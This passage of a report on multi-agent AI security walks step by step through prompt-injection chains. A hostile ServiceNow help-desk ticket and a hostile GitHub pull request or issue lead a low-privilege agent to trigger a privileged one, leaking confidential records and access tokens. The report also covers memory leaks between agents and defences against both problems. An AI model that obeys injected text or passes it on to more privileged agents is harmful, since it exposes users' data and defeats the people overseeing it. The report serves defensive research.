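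The security researcher agent can only read, while a chatbot that McMillin uses for testing has every permission. Anyone who compromised the chatbot would get the same access as by compromising a single all-purpose agent. McMillin accepts this because, he says, a failure affects only him. A company would need to keep such an agent away from real data, or remove it after testing.

#### One agent's goal in another agent's memory

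McMillin's agents had separate tool lists but originally shared one database table for their memories. The business agent's goal of making $1,000 a month reached the task manager, whose work was unrelated, and similar leaks followed between other agents. *Agent Memory Isolation* explains that an agent can retrieve such a goal from shared storage and let it shape unrelated work. The task manager was a confused agent, since nobody had attacked the system, but an attacker who could write to the shared memory could have used the same route.

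The fix gives each agent its own section of the memory. McMillin's code defines each agent under a fixed name, and the tool server uses that name to select the section. The model can't read or change the name, so it can't retrieve another agent's memories by supplying that agent's name. McMillin calls the arrangement simple and expects to need something stronger soon. It works while he writes all the agents himself, but an outside developer might be able to give an agent the name of another agent.

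Another home system had the same problem on OpenClaw. *My Financial Agent Knew My Kid’s Rocket League Rank* describes an add-on for storing memories that gave every agent access to a single pool. At one point, 16 of the pool's 17 memories came from a family member's assistant, and the software was inserting them into every agent's context, including those of the financial and coaching agents. The add-on kept collecting memories for two days after the operator thought he had turned it off. The pool grew to 56 memories, including business decisions and references to login details.

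In both systems, the agents shared a component that undid the separation between them. Saltzer and Schroeder advised minimising shared mechanisms because of this danger. Both cases also support AWS's advice to separate agents' memory as well as their tools.

#### Delegation between agents

McMillin says he still has to solve delegation, where one agent gives work to another. The difficulty is passing on the identity of whoever made the original request. If the task manager hands over all its credentials, the second agent gets more access than it needs, but if the second agent uses only its own credentials, the tool server may be unable to identify whose request it is serving.

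McMillin has also built a relay that lets two copies of the model Claude exchange messages, so he doesn't have to copy text between them when debugging. He warns that it isn't ready for real use, because text from one model enters the other's context and nothing narrows what the receiving model can do in response. His tool lists limit each agent separately but don't control the messages between agents. The shrinking scopes and credential brokers tested elsewhere could help with permissions, but he doesn't report using either.

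#### A detector that blocked real work

McMillin also runs a model meant to detect prompt injections. With its original settings, it blocked dozens of legitimate tasks, such as one about including the server's time in a program's responses. He discovered this weeks later while reading its logs. The model also wrongly blocked a memory lookup during the talk. An agent that researches security is especially hard to accommodate because its normal work involves discussing attacks. The tool server's limits don't have this problem because they depend on which action an agent requests, not the subject of the text.

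Limited context caused another problem. When an agent that studies security logs fills its context, the software normally deletes the oldest messages first. An attacker could space out attempts so that the context never held more than one at a time. McMillin's software now marks events such as a refused permission and keeps them when it deletes other text. On a very long job, the marked events could fill the context.

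### Separating agents for security or for other reasons

McMillin argues that shorter tool lists improve an agent's work as well as its security, because descriptions of irrelevant tools use up tokens and distract the model. This is plausible, and similar reasoning led Shahine to separate his home-sensor and travel agents. Neither reports comparing the same tasks before and after the change.

Adding specialists doesn't always save money. McMillin's coding setup ran all five of his review agents on every task, and each used about 250,000 tokens, or 1.25 million in total. He noticed the waste in his cost records before he saw it in the results.

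Deciding how to divide work among agents is separate from deciding what each agent can access. OpenAI recommends keeping short tasks in the main agent and warns that subagents editing the same files must coordinate their changes. Such subagents may finish a job sooner, but an attacker who compromises one can alter files that the others rely on. By contrast, Shahine's mail agent and McMillin's security researcher would still lack certain tools if an attacker controlled everything they wrote.

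Neither operator reports how many attacks the system faced, how many succeeded, or how a single agent with the same tools would have done. A home system may also attract few attackers, so it can go a long time without a leak even if its limits are weak. Operators report only the failures they noticed, sometimes late. McMillin's detector blocked work for weeks, and the OpenClaw memory pool kept growing after its operator thought he had stopped it. A successful injection designed to leave no visible trace would be harder to notice than either of these failures.

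## Two cases where a low-privilege agent set off a privileged one

The restricted agent in Shahine's home got private email by asking a more powerful agent for it. Security researchers have demonstrated the same weakness in two larger systems, ServiceNow's Now Assist and the code repository of Google's Agent Development Kit. In both, the agent that read the hostile text had few tools but could set off another agent that had more. Neither report describes a theft by a real attacker.

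### A help-desk ticket that enlisted a second agent

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run help desks and other internal services. Its AI product, Now Assist, lets agents enlist each other for tasks they can't finish alone. ServiceNow's *Exploring Now Assist AI agents* describes an orchestrator that routes tasks and arranges more help when an agent has trouble. In November 2025, the security company AppOmni published researcher Aaron Costello's account of how an attacker could exploit this feature.

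The orchestrator can enlist a second agent only if the language model supports the feature, the two agents are on the same team, and the second agent's settings make it discoverable. All three conditions held by default. Customers could choose between two models, and both supported the feature. Publishing agents to the same chat channel put them on one team and made them discoverable. A customer could therefore connect a harmless agent to a powerful one without realising it.

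Costello tested two agents that come with the product. One reads and categorises help-desk tickets. The other can read, create and change tickets and similar records. He made both available only to an administrator. Because a Now Assist agent by default has the rights of whoever starts it, this restriction meant that both agents always ran with an administrator's rights.

The attack went through a series of decisions about whom to trust:

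1. The software let a user with few rights file a ticket. This user could write anything in the description but couldn't read other people's tickets.
2. An administrator asked the categorising agent to deal with the ticket, and the software gave the agent the administrator's rights.
3. The agent read the description and treated the hostile instructions in it as part of its task.
4. The instructions required a change that the categorising agent had no tool for. The orchestrator enlisted the records agent, which was on the same team.
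5. The records agent copied the text of a confidential ticket into the attacker's ticket. The access rules allowed this because the administrator could read one ticket and edit the other.
6. The attacker opened their own ticket and read the confidential text.

The access checks were all correct for an administrator, but none of them covered who had written the instructions. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got the agents to make a malicious user an administrator and to email the contents of records to an outsider.

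As in OMNI-LEAK, the attacker left text in a record and waited for someone with more rights to use the assistant. The main difference is that OMNI-LEAK designed its own system, while ServiceNow's default settings connected these agents.

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the software was working as intended, and changed its documentation to explain the risk. Costello told The Hacker News that the behaviour "isn't a bug in the AI" and results from certain default options. Customers therefore had no patch to install and had to change their own settings.

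### Fixes for the ServiceNow attack

AppOmni advises customers to put agents with different jobs on separate teams, so that an agent that only reads tickets can't enlist one that changes them. An attacker could still use a hostile ticket to misuse whatever the agents within one team can do.

It also recommends running powerful tools in supervised mode, where the user approves each action. Costello found that the attacks succeeded only when tools ran without supervision. An administrator who asked an agent to categorise a ticket would probably be surprised by a request to copy text from another ticket, but might miss it if they approve dozens of changes a day. Customers should also leave off the override setting, disabled by default, that makes all of an agent's tools run unsupervised if even one of them does.

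ServiceNow has also introduced role masking, which restricts an agent to the roles (sets of permissions) that its task needs, even when an administrator starts it (*ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio*). ServiceNow's *Enable Role Masking for Agents* (2026) warns that agents without masking inherit all the user's roles, which can increase the risk of privilege escalation and accidental data exposure.

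Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, says newer versions turn masking on and require customers to configure it. If a customer limits a workflow to certain roles, the agents and tools inside it can't use any others, so permissions shrink as work passes down, as in Muruaga's calculation. ServiceNow says new installations also apply a deny-by-default rule to agents and workflows, so someone has to explicitly permit access.

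Masking should stop attacks that need administrator privileges, such as the one that created a new administrator. It would probably do less against the theft of the confidential ticket, because the records agent needs permission to read and change tickets for its ordinary work, and the theft required little more than that.

Customers can also give an agent a fixed identity of its own. ServiceNow's *Define security controls for an AI agent* notes that this identity may have more access than the person using the agent, and role masking doesn't apply to it. ServiceNow's *Building AI Agents Guide* treats who may start an agent separately from whose identity it runs under. A developer could therefore let every employee start an agent that has far greater rights than they do.

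In the guide's sample workflow, a new high-priority ticket automatically starts agents that normally run as the employee assigned to the ticket. The sample limits these agents to two roles. Without such a limit, anyone who could file a high-priority ticket could start agents with all the rights of the employee assigned to it.

Any limit based on a user's rights also depends on the software identifying the user correctly. In October 2025, Costello reported a separate flaw that let someone who hadn't logged in impersonate another user and do whatever that user could do. According to TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation*, ServiceNow rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and on 30 October fixed it for most of the customers it hosts. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that attackers had used it.

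### A pull request that started a privileged agent

Google keeps the Python version of its Agent Development Kit in a public repository on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Anyone can propose a change, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. Dan Lisichkin (2026), a researcher at the security company Pillar Security, describes in *I'll Just Call You* how AI agents in the repository helped with this work.

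A triage agent read pull requests from the public and had three tools, for viewing, labeling and commenting on them. A more privileged agent could review code and follow other instructions, but only a comment from a trusted account could start it. The receptionist was a program with fixed rules that routed each of these comments to the right workflow.

The triage agent posted its comments through an account called adk-bot. GitHub listed this account as a collaborator, a status that the project also gave to trusted people. The attack again passed through several trust decisions:

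1. The project let anyone open a pull request, and the triage agent read it.
2. Hostile text in the pull request led the triage agent to post a comment addressed to the privileged agent.
3. GitHub correctly showed adk-bot as the author of the comment.
4. The workflow accepted the comment because adk-bot was a collaborator.
5. The routing program passed the attacker's text to the privileged agent as its instructions.

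The workflow checked who had posted the comment, but a stranger had caused it to be posted. Suppose the clinic's appointments specialist posted notes through a nurse's account, and the records specialist obeyed requests from nurses. A patient who could influence a note's wording could then instruct the records specialist. Signing the notes wouldn't help, because the signatures would be genuine.

Lisichkin tested this chain on a copy of Google's setup. The triage agent ignored his first attempts, but it complied once the hostile text resembled a normal step in the project's guidelines. Another researcher had already made the live triage agent post harmless text, so hostile instructions could influence the real agent too.

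The privileged agent was supposed to work only through a set of GitHub tools, but a missing setting also let it run commands on the machine. Lisichkin could use those commands to obtain the workflow's access token. With the token, an attacker couldn't add code to the project but could edit other people's comments, submit reviews as the automated reviewer and change labels. The attacker could have made a malicious pull request look as if a maintainer had asked for a review and the reviewer had approved the code.

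### Google's response and the second finding

Pillar reported the problem on 2 June 2026. Google made the repository more secure and credited the finding, but didn't pay a reward. It reasoned that the attacker would also need to deceive a person, because a maintainer would still have to merge the malicious pull request.

Soon after Lisichkin's discovery, the repository gained two more agents with the same weakness. One read issues (reports of bugs and other problems) from the public and posted an analysis of some of them. The other wrote code to fix an issue when a trusted account asked it to. The first agent also posted as adk-bot, a trusted account, so hostile text in an issue could make the first agent start the second.

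This time the privileged agent had access to more valuable credentials, including the long-lived token for adk-bot and a key to a Google Cloud account. A filter allowed it to run only two programs, but one of them could start others, and the filter didn't check what the agent wrote to files. Lisichkin sent Google a video of the full chain, which began with a hostile issue and ended with the token on a server the attacker controlled.

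He couldn't tell from public information whether the token would have let an attacker put code directly into the project's main branch. Google judged the impact smaller because new code passes through another internal import and review step. It confirmed that the cloud key gave access to services including Vertex AI, its platform for building AI systems, though in a separate project used for managing GitHub.

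Google had removed the affected workflows by 2 July and confirmed the fix on 21 July. Google's guide to securing agents built with the kit uses a demonstration agent that handles refunds.

### What human approval still prevented

In the first chain, the stolen token couldn't merge a pull request, so even an attacker who controlled everything the two agents did would have needed a maintainer to let hostile code into the project. Lisichkin credits this kind of human check with preventing a compromise of the repository.

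But approval protected only the merge. It didn't stop the triage agent from starting the privileged one or protect the comments, reviews or credentials. In the second chain, the attacker would have stolen the credentials before any maintainer saw the new code.

The forged reviews could also have affected the approval, because they were meant to convince a maintainer that others had already checked the code. Shahine's approval step has the same weakness. A maintainer is safer reading the code and checking a log that the agents can't edit.

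### Inherited rights and borrowed identity

| | ServiceNow | Google's repository |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the hostile text | A ticket from a user with few rights | A pull request or issue from a stranger |
| First agent | Categorised tickets | Triaged pull requests or analysed issues |
| How it set off the second agent | Through the orchestrator | By posting a comment |
| Why the software allowed it | Both agents were on one team and had an administrator's rights | The comment came from a collaborator's account |
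| What the attacker could gain | Confidential records, an administrator's role | False reviews and, in the second chain, credentials |
| Company's response | Intended behaviour; changed the documentation | Fixed the workflows; no reward for the first report |

In the ServiceNow case, the agents inherited their rights from the administrator who started them. In Google's case, the triage agent used the identity of a trusted collaborator. Both are confused deputy problems, because the second agent used legitimate authority for someone who didn't have it.

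The ServiceNow case, which involved a commercial product, also shows that basing a specialist's scope on who is asking doesn't protect against text that someone else left in a record.

The triage agent's tools were about as narrow as its job allowed. But posting a comment could start the privileged agent, so the exposure formula would also count that agent's data and tools. A designer who looked only at the triage agent's tool list would miss this, because a rule in a different workflow created the connection. To calculate exposure properly, the designer has to find everything that reacts to an agent's output.

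### Controls that would have broken each chain

Google could have broken both of its chains by giving the public-facing agents an identity that the privileged workflows didn't accept. The hostile comment would still have appeared, but it wouldn't have started a privileged workflow. Lisichkin recommends giving agents separate, narrow identities instead of human accounts or long-lived tokens with broad rights. For ServiceNow's customers, the equivalent is to put the agents on separate teams.

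Typed returns would also have stopped the attack in both cases. The categorising agent could have returned only a category from a fixed list, and the triage agent could have chosen only from labels and prewritten comments, so neither could have passed the attacker's request to another agent. The triage agent would have been less helpful to contributors with unusual problems, but prewritten comments could have covered the common ones.

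David C endorses a stricter defence, that an agent's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. After opening the attacker's ticket, ServiceNow's agents would have lost access to the confidential one, because the attacker couldn't read it. The rule would need an exception to let the agent set the ticket's category, but setting a category doesn't require access to other people's tickets. On GitHub, if the triage agent wrote a comment after reading a stranger's pull request, software following the rule would treat the comment as the stranger's.

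Limits on the second agent would have reduced the damage but wouldn't have stopped the agent from starting. Lisichkin considers the missing tool restriction decisive in the first Google chain. Without the ability to run commands, the privileged agent couldn't have exposed its token in the way he describes, and the GitHub tools it was supposed to use couldn't approve code or dismiss reviews. Narrow scope helps in these cases if the designer applies it to every agent in the chain.

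A person could also approve the start of a privileged agent. The approval request would have to show where the instruction came from, because a bare review request from adk-bot would look normal. More generally, Lisichkin says one agent should never start a more privileged one without a control that a prompt injection can't forge.

AppOmni also recommends monitoring, by comparing the original task with the tools the agents use, since a request to categorise a ticket shouldn't end with a change to the ticket's description. This might catch an attack that other controls missed, but AppOmni gives no figures for how often it works.

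### What two cases can't show about frequency

AppOmni and Pillar both sell security products and benefit when customers worry about this kind of attack. AppOmni's article promotes AgentGuard, a monitoring product that Costello built. But ServiceNow and Google, whose systems they tested, confirmed the most important facts. According to ServiceNow's documentation, agents without role masking inherit all of the user's roles, and Google accepted in its reply to Pillar that the first report demonstrated token theft.

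Pillar describes its finding as the first practical, real-world case of one agent exploiting another in a production system. Press coverage repeated the claim, including *Google touché par une première* (Baba Aissa, 2026) on the French news site Numerama. Whether the claim is true depends on what counts as a real-world case. The vulnerable agents were running in a live repository, but Lisichkin tested his first attack chain on a copy. AppOmni had demonstrated a similar attack on a commercial product about nine months earlier.

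Other reports suggest that the problem isn't peculiar to these two systems. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent*, reported in July that one compromised agent on Google's AI platform could take over every other agent in the same project. In October, Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP*, reported that a malicious request could travel onwards in the name of a trusted agent. (MCP is a standard way of connecting agents to tools.)

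These cases don't show how often such attacks succeed, because researchers look for systems that seem vulnerable and publish the attacks that work. Neither Costello nor Lisichkin reports how many attempts he made or how many other systems he examined, and AppOmni doesn't estimate how many ServiceNow customers kept the risky defaults. Lisichkin found that other people had tried to inject instructions in Google's repository, but this doesn't show that any of them completed an attack.

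Counting entries in public databases wouldn't solve this. The AI Agent Index lists AppOmni's work as risk research and explicitly not as an incident report. The OECD's incident monitor has an entry on Pillar's demonstration, titled *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python*. The entry, which contains AI-generated text, classifies the demonstration as an incident whose harm was "not merely potential". A count based on these labels would include Pillar's demonstration but not AppOmni's, even though both came from researchers.
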